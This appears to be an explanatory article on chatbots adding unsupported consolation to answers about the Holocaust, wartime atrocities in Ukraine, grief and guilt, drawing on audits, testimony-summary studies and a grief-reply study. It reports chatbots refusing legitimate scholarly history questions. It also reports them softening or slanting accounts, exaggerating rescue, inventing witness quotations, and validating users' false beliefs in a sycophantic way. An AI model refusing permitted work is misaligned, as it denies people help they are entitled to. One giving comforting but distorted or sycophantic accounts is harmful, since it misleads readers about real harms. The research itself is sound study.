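# Consolation by language models in discussions of atrocity, grief and moral failure

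## What it means for an assistant to turn toward comfort

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are chat programs built on large language models. People ask them about massacres, write to them after a death in the family, and describe to them things they regret having done. A common complaint is that assistants console too readily, for example by ending an account of a massacre with a lesson, telling a mourner that time heals, or telling someone who has hurt a friend that everybody makes mistakes. Researchers in different fields have studied parts of this complaint under different names, and their results do not all agree.

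An invented exchange about a real event illustrates the complaint. A user asks an assistant what happened at Oradour-sur-Glane. The assistant replies only with these facts. On 10 June 1944, Waffen-SS soldiers surrounded the French village, shot the men in barns, shut the women and children in the church and set fire to it. They killed 643 people, and one woman escaped from the church alive.

The assistant could give the same reply, word for word, and add one sentence: "Yet Oradour also reminds us of the resilience of the human spirit, and by honouring the victims we make sure that such horrors never happen again."

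The plain reply and the consoling reply give the same date, killers, method and number of dead, so someone checking the history would mark them the same. The consoling reply adds a sentence that uses "yet" and "also" to set resilience against the killing, although almost everyone in the village died and the reply mentions nobody who recovered. The sentence also includes an unsupported promise that remembering will prevent a repetition. It comes last, so it is what the reader leaves with, though removing it would lose nothing the user asked for.

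The reply could have mentioned remembrance without this problem. If it had ended by noting that France left the ruins standing as a memorial, the user would have learned one more fact about Oradour and could have checked it.

The user in this exchange didn't ask to feel better, and may be a student with an essay due, living in another country eighty years after the event. A text can console even when no one is mourning, though we usually think of consolation as something one person offers another who is in pain. Here the only apparent discomfort comes from reading about a burning church, and the extra sentence relieves it.

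### Comfort reframing and its forms

The extra sentence is a case of comfort reframing, which means presenting a grave harm as less bad, more meaningful or more hopeful than the facts given support. Comfort that the facts do support doesn't count. If survivors did rebuild a town, an answer that mentions it is reporting, and if the user's own account of a bereavement includes some relief, an answer may take that up. The contrasting response, acknowledgement, is to say plainly that the harm happened and how bad it was, without adding anything to offset it.

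Some comfort reframing works by omission. An answer can use milder wording, such as "the villagers lost their lives," which is true of Oradour but omits the soldiers and their guns. It can also leave out the worst details. ScienceBlog's *Why ChatGPT Can't Handle Holocaust Stories* reports that the Cornell historian Jan Burzlaff gave ChatGPT the testimony of Luisa D., a Holocaust survivor who was seven when she fled into the Polish forests in 1942. ChatGPT's summary omitted that, when thirst became extreme, her mother cut her own finger with a stone and spread the blood on Luisa's lips.

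That one omission is weak evidence of softening. Every summary drops most of what it summarises, and this detail was tender as well as terrible, so losing it made the story colder as well as milder. Stronger evidence would show that summaries drop the worst details more often than other details of equal importance. In a chapter of *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory*, by Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues (2026), a research group at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes "sanitized language" in chatbot histories and connects it with the avoidance of politically charged terms. Such mild wording is also ambiguous, because caution about politics and a pull toward comfort could produce the same bland sentence.

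Other forms add something. A silver lining is a good said to have come from the harm, such as growth, resilience or a closer family. A hopeful turn is a move to hope, healing or a lesson learned, often at the end of an answer. The Los Angeles group reports both in accounts of atrocity, calls them "optimism bias", and lists stock phrases such as "beacon of hope" and "an important lesson". A hopeful turn can also come earlier in an answer. A writer for The Forward, an American Jewish newspaper, tested an AI called Genesis on the Holocaust and found that its optimism was the closest it came to distortion, as its answers kept repeating that "many people" stood against the Nazis. Each use of the phrase may be defensible, depending on how one counts, but the repetition tilts the account.

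The remaining forms can occur only in replies to a person. Minimising treats someone's distress as smaller or more ordinary than it is. In *Incongruent Positivity*, a study of replies to people seeking support online, Almajed and ALdayel give the example of a user burned out at school who is told that everyone goes through this and advised to drink water and take walks. They label such replies "minimizing", and use separate labels for replies that dismiss the concern and replies that make unrealistic promises.

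Independently of those labels, they record how each reply reframes the trouble. A reply may present it as a chance to grow, as temporary, as having a bright side or as an occasion for gratitude, or it may offer a similar experience of the speaker's own. Keeping the two sets of labels separate is a good decision because "this will pass" is sometimes true and sometimes welcome, and separate labels let them test whether it misfires instead of assuming so. Their central concept is a mismatch between a person's need for acknowledgement and the positive reply they get. Comfort reframing is broader, since it also covers replies to people who have shown no such need, such as the student asking about Oradour.

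Reassurance about guilt tells people who have done wrong, or fear they have, that they did less wrong than they believe. *Claude's Constitution*, a document by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) that the AI company Anthropic uses in training its model Claude, discusses an owner whose pet died of a preventable illness that nobody caught in time. The owner asks whether they could have done something differently. Answering "nothing" would be comforting but false. The document suggests that Claude could point out that hindsight brings a clarity the owner lacked at the time, and that the grief reflects how much they cared. Both remarks console the owner without implying that the illness was unpreventable. The line between reassurance and comfort reframing can be fine, but reassurance crosses it when it changes the answer to the owner's question.

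### Empathy, refusal and sycophancy

Empathy is directed at the person, while comfort reframing changes how the harm is portrayed. An assistant could open its reply about Oradour with "this is hard to read" without making the killing seem less bad. Almajed and ALdayel include an example of harmless empathy in which a user is stressed about a job interview, and the reply is that this sounds tough, followed by a question about what is making it worse.

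Warmth and distortion are distinct in principle, but they may still occur together. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to give warmer answers and then tested them on tasks with right and wrong answers. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They were also more likely to validate a user's false belief, particularly when the message expressed sadness. The errors included conspiracy theories and bad medical advice, so the experiment does not measure consolation about grave harms. However, the results make it harder to assume that developers can make a model warmer without changing anything else.

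Comfort reframing gives the user a slanted account, whereas a refusal gives none. Both can come from caution about painful subjects. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, an introduction to language models for researchers, notes that assistants sometimes reject legitimate scholarly questions about historical events because the wording resembles something their safety training taught them to avoid. Empathy and withdrawal can also occur in the same reply. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* describes a chatbot that nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the user to reach out to someone, yet pulled back from the conversation. Only 41 percent of its replies named a specific resource such as a crisis line. That is a serious failure, but withdrawing after expressing empathy does not make the user's situation look better than it is. A study that counted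 every unsatisfying reply to a suffering person as "consolation" would confuse problems that need different fixes.

Sycophancy is the concept closest to comfort reframing and the easiest to confuse with it. It means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or of their interests. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose three conditions that must all hold for a reply to be sycophantic, so warmth alone does not qualify. First, the user must express a belief, preference, assumption or view of themselves, openly or by implication. Second, the reply must shift toward what the user expressed. Third, the shift must damage "epistemic integrity", for instance by weakening the reply's factual grounding or leaving out a correction that was due.

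In the Oradour case, the user asked what happened and expressed no view, so there is nothing for the reply to shift toward. The consoling reply therefore fails the first condition and is not sycophantic, whatever else is wrong with it. The test requires something the user expressed, which rules out a wish for comfort inferred from the fact that nobody likes reading about murdered children. If a preference that all humans share were enough, every message would contain a cue and the condition would exclude nothing.

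Whether gratuitous consolation counts as sycophancy depends on the definition. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, reviewed the research and found no settled meaning for the term. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects several published descriptions, including one from 2021 of people who do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy". Gratuitous consolation fits that phrase well enough, but not the now popular definition in the same collection, under which a sycophantic model favours answers that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones.

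In conversations about guilt, sycophancy and comfort reframing overlap under almost any definition. When someone writes "I read my sister's diary, but anyone would have, right?", the wording is a cue to agree, and a reply that agrees against the evidence is both sycophantic and a comfort reframing. Questions without such a cue are very useful as evidence because, if the hopeful ending still appears, flattery of the user's views cannot explain it.

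### How a language model becomes an assistant

Any explanation of the habit has to place it somewhere in training, which has two main steps. The first produces a base model, a language model that has learned only to continue text. Developers repeatedly adjust it to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of writing. Barolo describes one open collection of three trillion such pieces, about 85 percent of them from a general crawl of the web. A base model does not follow instructions, so if given the question about Oradour, it might continue with four more exam questions. It may still have picked up consoling habits, since its training texts presumably include memorial speeches and school websites.

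Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with examples of good answers to typical requests, which the model learns to reproduce. Barolo reports roughly 13,000 such examples for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, and millions for many modern systems. If the example answers about tragedies tend to end with a lesson, the model can learn that ending along with the facts.

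In preference training, a part of post-training, a model learns to produce the answers that raters choose over others. The raters may be people or other AI systems, and they only have to compare answers, not write them. The effect can be large. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers, recounts that human raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of an earlier model more than a hundred times larger. About 40 people, most of them English speakers, supplied the human judgements for that training.

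Türkoğlu also warns that matching people's preferences does not establish truthfulness. Preference training need not make answers less faithful, though. On tasks that required InstructGPT to stick to a supplied text, it added unsupported information 21 percent of the time, against 41 percent for the older model. The claim that raters reward unsupported hope therefore needs evidence about hope in particular.

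Researchers should be able to find the stage of training at which the habit begins. The developers of a few open models, including the OLMo and Apertus families, have published copies saved after successive stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses these copies to follow a different change in behaviour across stages. Researchers could ask each copy the Oradour question and see when the extra sentence first appears.

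### Does it happen, is it a reflex, and is it bad?

People who complain about consoling chatbots tend to make three claims together. One is that chatbots' answers about grave harms contain comfort that the facts do not support. Testing this claim requires counting how often it happens, in which models and on which subjects. A handful of striking examples is not enough, because people save the striking ones. Even a high count would not show that the habit is peculiar to machines, since human writers also end on lessons. A fair comparison needs human answers to the same questions.

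A model's turn to comfort is a reflex if it occurs whether or not the facts give grounds for hope. Suppose a tester writes a hundred accounts of disasters in which the survivors rebuilt and a hundred in which nobody did, and asks a model to summarise them all. If 80 summaries of the first set and 10 of the second end hopefully, the model's hopeful endings depend mostly on the facts. If the numbers are 80 and 78, the facts have little effect. A test that used only the stories of rebuilding could not distinguish the two models, because both would give 80 hopeful endings.

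The claim that assistants console reflexively is therefore a hypothesis, and evidence that they often console does not confirm it. It is quite possible that their consolation is only partly reflexive. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a related tendency to give more benevolent answers than people do. Changing the framing of the prompt altered the size of this tendency but did not remove it, and changing the language never reversed its direction. Consolation might similarly respond to the situation only up to a point.

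Neither of the other answers settles whether turning toward comfort is bad. A stock closing line could appear in every discussion of an atrocity and do no damage if readers skip it, while a rare one could do a great deal if it persuades someone that a wrong they did needs no repair. Much depends on whether the comfort leaves the reader with a false idea of the harm being discussed, and on whether the reader wanted comfort, since a widow may welcome a gentle sentence that a historian would cut.

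## Chatbot accounts of the Holocaust and other wartime atrocities

The criticism that chatbots turn atrocities into hopeful stories comes mainly from the AI and Cultural Heritage Lab at the University of California, Los Angeles. Todd Presner, a professor of European languages and transcultural studies, directs the lab, and its members wrote the chapter on "optimism bias" in the white paper by Lee and colleagues. They grant that language models often get the facts of well-documented events right, but they report that models tend to recast atrocities as "redemptive narratives", in which suffering leads to something that seems to make up for it, and to attach moral lessons.

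The chapter summarises a longer essay by the same group, *Uncritical Fabulation and Holocaust Vibe*, which appeared in an online series where several contributors respond to an opening provocation. The University of Sussex's event notice, *Digital Memory Dialogues II live online discussion* (2026), describes the essay as "detailed analysis" of model outputs. The white paper supports its claim about optimism with typical phrases but gives no prompts, coding rules or rates. It names ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok as examples of models that shape public understanding of history, but does not compare how hopeful they are.

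Close reading, the literary scholar's method of studying a text's wording in detail, suits part of this claim. A scholar can show that the phrase "beacon of hope" changes an account of a ghetto, and someone who has read many such accounts can recognise a pattern in them. But "tends to" could mean a third of all answers or nearly every one, and phrases picked for being typical can't be used to estimate how many answers follow the pattern.

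The phrases also differ in how far they soften the harm. The group lists "humanity's darkest chapter" as an overused metaphor, "an important lesson" as a tidy moral and "resilience" as a mark of optimism. Only "resilience" is plainly a silver lining. Writers have used "humanity's darkest chapter" for so many events that it conveys nothing specific about this one, but it still acknowledges that the event was extremely bad. Counting all three phrases as optimism would therefore overstate how much comfort chatbots give.

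Presner's group sees comfort as part of a broader problem they call "history as vibe", meaning an account that feels right because it resembles other accounts, and whose accuracy is "coincidental, not foundational". They attribute this to the way a model assembles likely sequences of words from what people have already written, so that its output tends toward what is typical of that writing. They compare the result to stock footage in a film, which supplies atmosphere while smoothing over contradictions and less familiar voices.

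If chatbots learn hopeful phrases from the texts they are trained on, those phrases should be roughly as common in school websites, museum leaflets and newspaper features about the Holocaust as they are in chatbots' answers. The habit would then not be peculiar to machines. Stock phrases should also be most common on topics where a model has had the least training text. For example, answers about a massacre in a small Ukrainian town should contain fewer specific facts than answers about Auschwitz, and more phrases such as "dark chapter" and "important lessons".

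Even an inherited habit could have new effects, because people increasingly read the chatbot's answer instead of the sources. In another chapter of the white paper, Robert Ehrenreich and Michael Haley Goldman report that visits to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's online encyclopedia from ChatGPT links rose dramatically in the first nine months of 2025. They cannot count the readers who saw the same links but stopped at the summary, for whom a closing line about resilience would be the last thing they read on the subject.

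### Moral statements in answers from 2023

An audit of older chatbots provides some of the numbers missing from the Los Angeles chapter. For *High-Risk Memories*, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026) wrote 74 questions about atrocities in Ukraine during the Second World War. They put them to ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and collected 666 answers. The questions covered the murder of Jews and violence against Poles and Ukrainians, including how many people died, who killed them and whether a particular organisation was to blame. The researchers started a new chat for each question so that earlier answers could not affect later ones.

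The audit used answers collected in September 2023. Google has since replaced Bard with Gemini, Microsoft has turned Bing Chat into Copilot, and all three companies have replaced their models several times. The audit's rates are therefore weak evidence of what a chatbot would write today.

Two coders checked the answers against an account the researchers had compiled from the work of Western and Ukrainian historians. They also recorded whether each answer contained a "moralising statement". They agreed almost perfectly on the quarter of the answers that both coded, with an average Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.93. The results varied considerably between chatbots.

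| Chatbot | Answers with a moralising statement | Largest reported swing | Usual wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | More than half in English and Russian, fewer in Ukrainian | Every English answer on atrocities against Ukrainians, against 40 to 50 percent for most other topics | Harsh descriptions, such as "horrific crimes" |
| Bard | Second most often overall; most in Ukrainian, fewer in Russian | Over 80 percent of English answers on specific attacks on Poles, about 20 percent of Russian answers to the same questions | "Dark chapters", often with a lesson at the end |
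| Bing Chat | 20 to 25 percent | Over 60 percent of Ukrainian answers on atrocities against Ukrainians, none of the English ones | "Tragic" or "brutal" |

The second column records moralising, which is not the same as comfort. The coders marked an answer as moralising if it used a negative evaluative word such as "horrific" or "hideous", stressed the importance of remembering, or called the event part of a dark or complicated past. In September 1941, German forces and their helpers murdered some 33,000 Jews at Babyn Yar, a ravine in Kyiv. An answer that called these shootings horrific would acknowledge the harm, but it would get the same mark as a more hopeful answer saying that by remembering Babyn Yar we can build a kinder world. An answer that called the shootings "a tragedy" would get the mark too, although that word arguably softens the event because it also describes disasters without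 perpetrators, such as floods and shipwrecks.

The descriptions of the wording distinguish harsh language from hopeful lessons. ChatGPT moralised most, but usually by describing the occupation or particular crimes in harsh terms. Bing Chat also mostly used harsh words and seldom said anything about the purpose of memory. Only Bard often went on to draw a lesson. Some of its answers called for remembrance as a way to "prevent similar atrocities from happening in the future", and others urged tolerance and understanding. A count of hopeful lessons alone might well have put Bard first and ChatGPT some way behind.

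Makhortykh and colleagues also found that, in all three languages, Bard usually put these statements at the end of its answers, as the conclusion. This is the audit's best evidence for the complaint about consoling last lines, and it closely resembles the invented sentence about Oradour. But the researchers give no percentage, and they do not report the same structure for the other two chatbots, though Bing Chat occasionally wrote something similar, calling on readers to create a world where such atrocities never recur.

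ChatGPT's most consoling statements were about the heroism of Ukrainians. According to several of its answers, most Ukrainians stayed out of Nazi crimes and helped the victims. It is defensible to say that most took no part in the killing, but not that most helped. Hiding a Jewish family in occupied Ukraine could bring death to the whole household, and the great majority of people neither killed nor hid anyone. Google's Genesis made a similar error in its repeated statements to The Forward's reporter that "many people" stood against the Nazis. Because rescue did happen, an answer can exaggerate it without inventing any events, and a fact-checker who looks only for false statements about particular people may miss the exaggeration.

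ChatGPT was the only one of the three chatbots that consistently warned users about risky questions, telling them to avoid generalisations and not to blame a whole nation for a few collaborators. This caution had little to do with comfort. Such warnings can be irritating but also correct, because the Kremlin has used the history of wartime collaboration to demonise Ukrainians, and Makhortykh and colleagues chose many of their questions with that propaganda in mind.

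### What made the statements come and go

The audit is an unusual test of whether moral statements follow the facts, because it asked about the same attacks in different languages. Bard added moral statements to more than four in five English answers about specific attacks on Poles and to about one in five Russian answers to the same questions. The gravity of the attacks cannot explain this difference, which could come from the training texts in each language, safety rules that Google applied unevenly, or different (and often wrong) information in the answers themselves.

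Chance could also explain some of the differences, because Makhortykh and colleagues asked each chatbot each question only once per language, and chatbots can answer the same question differently on different days. ChatGPT's lead over Bing Chat in English is probably real, since each gave 74 answers and ChatGPT's rate was over 50 percent, while Bing Chat's was no more than about 25 percent. The results for single atrocities are based on far fewer answers. In a group of ten questions, one answer that happened to include the word "tragic" would raise the rate by ten percentage points, so a rate of 100 percent or zero for such a group is weaker evidence than it looks.

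In English, ChatGPT moralised at least twice as often as Bing Chat, although both ran on versions of OpenAI's GPT models. This difference is hard to explain if a language model simply reproduces the average of its training texts, because the two products presumably drew on similar texts. Either later training, Microsoft's changes to the product, or Bing Chat's use of search results mattered, or the GPT versions differed more than their shared name suggests.

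The audit gives mixed support to the idea that models moralise most about the subjects they know least about. Consistent with this idea, Bard and Bing Chat seldom moralised when answering general questions about the Holocaust, which Bard at least often answered accurately, and Bard moralised heavily about specific attacks on Poles, which are less famous. But the general questions included how many people died and whether a named person was responsible, and a question about a number tends to get a shorter and drier answer than a question about a massacre. ChatGPT also moralised roughly as often on general questions about the Holocaust as on most other topics.

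Accuracy was poor throughout. Even the best combinations of chatbot and language matched the historians' account only about half the time. More than half of Bard's answers contained invented details, including quotations from witnesses who never existed. An answer could therefore describe events that never happened and end with a solemn lesson about the duty to remember. Some errors made the crimes look larger. When asked how many Jews died at Babyn Yar in September 1941, ChatGPT gave a range of 30,000 to 60,000, most of which is above the established figure.

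Makhortykh and colleagues worry more that chatbots treat atrocities unevenly than that they offer comfort. If a chatbot calls one massacre horrific and draws a lesson from it, then describes another in neutral terms, readers may conclude that the second mattered less. The researchers also see a danger in uniformity, because repeating the same abstract sentence after every atrocity erases what was particular to each. They suggest that developers settle on a standard for framing such events. Plain acknowledgement would avoid much of this dilemma. For any well-documented massacre, a chatbot can state in any language who killed whom, how, and in what numbers, without adding a sentence about the dark pages of history.

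### Newer audits

Later studies have used more questions and more recent models, but they have mostly looked for false claims. In *Preserving Historical Truth*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) assembled 500 contested events from 45 countries. They paired each event with a factual account and a revisionist one, and asked models about it in 11 kinds of situation meant to resemble real use. When the prompts were neutral, the models' answers were closer to the factual accounts. This is some evidence against the idea that models play down atrocities without being prompted to, since playing down crimes is a large part of revisionism. It doesn't show whether models add hopeful endings, because an accurate account ending with a line about resilience would still be closer to the factual version.

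The Lucy Family Institute at the University of Notre Dame has described a study that used more than 3,500 prompts in seven languages on four conflicts, including the Vietnam War and the Yugoslav Wars. Its team found invented content, distorted chronology and bias toward the version of events most common in the data. Makhortykh presented further results from the 2023 answers at a conference in June 2026. According to *Misinformation in Chatbot Responses about the Holocaust and Ukraine*, Bruns's (2026) notes on the talk, these results also concerned accuracy, false details and whether the chatbots mentioned Russian propaganda.

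Todd Presner's lab is tracking how Claude, Grok, Gemini and ChatGPT respond to questions about the Holocaust over an extended period (Brenner, 2026, *Team led by Todd Presner receives $308,000 grant*). The results could show whether hopeful answers are becoming rarer, but only if the coders mark lessons, silver linings and harsh words separately, which the 2023 audit did not do.

The lab also plans to test whether models become more accurate when they consult authoritative sources while answering. This might greatly reduce errors in dates and numbers. Its effect on consolation is harder to predict, because museums and memorial sites also write about hope and lessons, which a model quoting them faithfully would repeat.

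### What ChatGPT left out of survivors' testimonies

Jan Burzlaff's test of ChatGPT, published in *Rethinking History* in 2025, examined what the chatbot leaves out. Burzlaff asked it to summarize five testimonies that Holocaust survivors gave in 1995 in La Paz, Kraków and Connecticut. Reporters focused on an omission from Luisa D.'s testimony, the blood from her mother's cut finger. In the publisher's release on Scimex, *Chat GPT overlooks heartbreaking details of the Holocaust*, Burzlaff says that ChatGPT "essentially" ignored how much the survivors suffered emotionally.

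The shorter the summary, the more easily compression alone could have produced that omission. If a survivor's two-hour testimony runs to 15,000 words, a 300-word summary is 2 percent as long. The wording of Burzlaff's request also matters, because asking for the main events will produce a different summary from asking what the child went through. Neither the release nor ScienceBlog's report gives the length of the summaries or the wording of the request.

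The omission also fits some forms of comfort reframing better than others. A model that favors redemptive stories would be expected to keep the mother's act, which shows love and sacrifice in the middle of a genocide. A model that avoids blood and bodily suffering, or drops details that don't advance the plot, would be more likely to leave it out. The best-known example of chatbots softening Holocaust testimony is therefore, if anything, slight evidence against the claim that they emphasize hopeful details.

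Burzlaff's other examples show failures other than offering comfort. Samuel W. told interviewers in Kraków that he received 25 lashes in a concentration camp without groaning once, and that a German officer praised him for it. According to ScienceBlog, ChatGPT could handle the facts of the beating but missed what is disturbing about the way he told it, decades later and without visible emotion. Jacobo B., speaking in La Paz, described hiding a ring under his tongue when discovery would have meant death. His memories jumped between Kraków, the forests and the Austrian Alps, and ChatGPT sorted such accounts into categories.

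These summaries impose order on testimony without necessarily making it more hopeful. Burzlaff's students praised ChatGPT for organising testimonies into themes such as "childhood in hiding" and "wartime trauma", which are useful for finding a passage in a large archive. Neither heading makes the Holocaust sound better than it was. Burzlaff's deeper objection is that a tidy summary is an attempt to clarify something that "cannot be resolved", and this could apply even to a summary that is bleak throughout.

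A fairly simple comparison would show whether ChatGPT softens a testimony or only shortens it. Readers who don't know the study's purpose would rate how important each detail of a long testimony is to the story. The researcher would then match 20 gruesome or humiliating details with 20 others rated equally important, such as a change of hiding place or the name of a person who betrayed the family. If ChatGPT's summary kept five of each kind, it would have shortened the story evenly. If it kept two of the gruesome or humiliating details and eight of the others, it would have softened the story. The researcher would repeat this with many testimonies, because one is too few to trust.

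The result would be much easier to interpret alongside summaries by historians, written to the same length and for the same purpose, and a longer ChatGPT summary of the same testimony. If the historians also kept two and eight, ChatGPT's omissions would match a reticence that people share, perhaps out of respect for the speaker. Doubling the length should restore gruesome details at the same rate as the rest if ChatGPT only lacked space, whereas a model that avoids them will fill the extra space with something else. Scoring the summaries would still require judgement, since "her mother did everything to keep her alive" alludes to the cut finger without mentioning it.

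Comparing models with one another would be cheaper than recruiting historians, but it would miss a habit they all share. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) uses this approach to study "soft censorship", its term for a model's failure to mention something that most other models report. One of its examples is an answer about Stalin that leaves out accusations of genocide. The method works well for finding a model that omits what the others include, but if every model omitted the mother's cut finger, it would not detect the omission.

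An experiment with product reviews gives some reason to think that language models' summaries can change a text's tone as well as shorten it. UC San Diego reported that people who read models' summaries of the reviews said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, against 52 percent for those who read the originals. The researchers tried 18 ways of reducing the models' shortcomings, and none worked in every case. However, making a headset sound better than its reviews do is very different from making a ghetto sound less terrible.

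The question matters to archives because researchers already use language models to process testimony in bulk. *The Shape of Testimony* (2026), for example, uses OpenAI's GPT models to compare oral history archives and reports that samples of segments were checked by hand to confirm that the models were consistent. Such checks are a sensible precaution against random error, but they would not necessarily show whether a model softens testimony, because a model that always omits the same kind of detail is still consistent.

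### Langer on the listener's wish for heroes

The American literary scholar Lawrence Langer described people softening survivors' stories long before chatbots existed. For *Holocaust Testimonies: The Ruins of Memory* (1991), he studied video interviews from an archive at Yale and paid as much attention to the interviewers as to the survivors. He found that the interviewers often steered the conversation toward courage, hope and liberation, even while the survivor was saying something else.

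In one interview, a survivor named Hanna F. attributes her survival to stupidity. The interviewers laugh and tell her that she had a lot of guts. She says no, there were no guts, it was sheer stupidity. The interviewers mean to be kind and may think she is being modest, but they have replaced her explanation with one they prefer, that she survived because she was brave. Their version implies, though nobody intends it, that the people who died had less courage.

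Langer's argument depends on a distinction between common memory and deep memory, which he took from Charlotte Delbo, a French writer who survived Auschwitz. Common memory places the camp in a life story, with a time before and after it. Deep memory brings the camp back as it was, unchanged by anything that came later. A survivor may have a happy marriage and grandchildren and still have the deep memory intact. A listener who hears about the grandchildren and concludes that the story ends well is wrongly treating common memory as if it resolved deep memory.

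Langer thinks the language of heroism also fails because praising people for choosing well makes sense only where a better choice was available. He used the phrase "choiceless choice" for situations in the camps in which every option led to somebody's death or degradation, so neither praise nor blame is appropriate. Jean Améry and Emmanuel Levinas, who both spent years in Nazi captivity, had made broader objections to finding meaning in such suffering.

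People used Anne Frank's story for consolation long before language models existed. Bunk's *Uncanny Testimony* recounts an AI researcher's trial of an Anne Frank chatbot from the company SchoolAI. When asked about Auschwitz, the chatbot turned to "hope and memories of better times". Anne Frank left no account of Auschwitz. Her diary breaks off on 1 August 1944, three days before her arrest, and she died at Bergen-Belsen early the next year. The chatbot therefore had none of her words about Auschwitz to draw on and supplied the hope itself.

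The 1955 Broadway play about her did something similar. It closes with a line she wrote in hiding in July 1944, before the arrest and the camps, that people are really good at heart. The play makes this line its final comment on everything that happened to her. Langer objected to that ending in an essay on how American theatre and film portray the Holocaust. If audiences, playwrights and interviewers have been doing this for decades, the texts models learn from must contain a great deal of it.

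### Whether teaching and commemoration may draw lessons

One reply to Langer is that a relentlessly bleak account can distort too. The philosopher Tzvetan Todorov argued in *Facing the Extreme* that moral life continued in the camps, where prisoners shared food, nursed each other and kept up friendships. Langer accused Todorov of using the camps to confirm a faith in human goodness he already held. They disagreed partly about proportion. An account is inaccurate if it leaves out the acts of kindness that took place or lets them dominate, and the second is the problem with ChatGPT's claim about Ukrainians.

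Survivors are also entitled to their own conclusions. Some of those who speak in schools do so to give pupils a message, and a few say that their experience taught them something of value. A summary that removed these conclusions to be unsparing would repeat the interviewers' mistake with Hanna F. in the opposite direction. Langer's argument requires that the lesson be the survivor's own. A summary could report that "Luisa D. said that her mother's love saved her", if she said it, but "Luisa D.'s story reminds us of the power of love" adds a lesson from the summariser.

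Commemoration also has purposes beyond describing the past. The Conference on Jewish Material Claims Against Germany, which negotiates compensation for victims of Nazi persecution, also pays for work to preserve the "memory and lessons of the Shoah", in the words of Brenner. It is also funding Presner's research into how chatbots tell this history, which is consistent with that work. A teacher with a class of fourteen-year-olds has good reason to ask what the killing of Europe's Jews should mean for them. A speaker who says "never again" at a memorial service is making a demand of the people present, without claiming that any good came of the murders. The phrase becomes a consolation when a speaker uses it as a prediction, so that remembering seems to guarantee safety.

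This reply justifies moral lessons where people have gathered to learn or mourn, or have asked for a lesson. It is a much weaker justification for a chatbot that adds one when asked how many people died. A chatbot that refused to discuss what pupils might learn would be useless to a teacher who wanted help with a lesson plan. But a user who asks who carried out the Lviv pogrom has not asked for a moral, and can draw one without help.

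The lessons in Bard's closing sentences were also too vague. Some were calls to learn from an event that didn't specify what to learn, and others were lessons about tolerance or hatred that would fit almost any atrocity. Bard could have ended its account of Babyn Yar with a more specific lesson. In late September 1941 the Germans put up notices ordering the Jews of Kyiv to assemble at a street corner with their documents, money and warm clothing. Many of those who came believed they were about to be resettled. This helps readers understand how the killers got tens of thousands of people to walk to the place of their own murder, and gives them some idea of what to be suspicious of in an official order.

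## Replies to people who are grieving

For a mourner, "time heals" is a claim about their own loss, so it is harder to skip than a moral at the end of a history answer. Almajed and ALdayel tested how often people and a language model make this kind of mistake in replies to Reddit posts. They classed 379 posts from r/grief and r/stress as severe concerns, and 366 from r/advice and a forum about undefined romantic relationships as mild. Each post came with a reply from another person, and the researchers had Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, write a second reply.

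Two trained annotators labelled the replies without knowing which ones came from a person. They called a reply dismissive if it brushed the concern aside, such as by telling someone overwhelmed by homework to stop overthinking and move on. They called it minimising if it made the problem seem smaller by offering generic advice, such as telling a burned-out student to drink water. They called it unrealistic if it offered an ideal unrelated to the person's situation, such as telling someone who had failed a test three times that self-belief would make everything "magically work out". These examples all come from school life, and none involves a death.

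### The corrected comparison

Almajed and ALdayel's bar chart shows that 64.2 percent of human replies to severe concerns were free of misplaced positivity, against 51.0 percent of the model's. In their main text, they misread the chart and report a much larger gap, 76.1 percent against 20.0 percent. The 76.1 percent is the figure for the model's replies to mild concerns, and the 20.0 percent is the share of human replies to mild concerns that were unrealistic.

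The chart is almost certainly right. Its percentages add up to about 100 for each group of replies, and an appendix repeats the figure of 64.2. The chart also fits the significance tests, in which the probability that chance alone would make human replies differ so much between mild and severe concerns is less than 1 in 10⁵⁰. With fewer than 400 posts in each group, a result that extreme could come from a difference between 11.2 and 64.2 percent, but not from one between 64.2 and 76.1 percent.

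| Replies | No misplaced positivity | Minimising | Dismissive | Unrealistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, severe concerns | 64.2% | 26.8% | 7.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, severe concerns | 51.0% | 33.0% | 15.4% | 0.5% |
| People, mild concerns | 11.2% | 56.8% | 11.9% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, mild concerns | 76.1% | 19.4% | 3.5% | 1.1% |

The gap for severe concerns is therefore 13 percentage points, not 56. The model still did worse than people and was dismissive about twice as often, but it did far better than they did when the concerns were mild.

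The very poor human result on mild concerns is probably partly due to the labels. Annotators counted generic or oversimplified advice as minimising, but people who post on r/advice are asking for advice. Annotators could label a stranger's blunt two-line tip as minimising even if it contained no comfort.

The annotators also chose which of the two replies gave more emotional relief, meaning comfort or reassurance rather than practical solutions. The paper's text mixes up some of these percentages too. On the most likely reading, the human reply gave more relief in 50.1 percent of severe cases and the model's in 33.8 percent, and the rest were ties or pairs in which neither helped. For mild concerns, the model's reply gave more relief in 65.8 percent of cases and the human reply in only 1.6 percent. These are paid annotators' opinions about what would relieve someone else, and nobody asked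 the people who had written the posts.

### Generic advice more than silver linings

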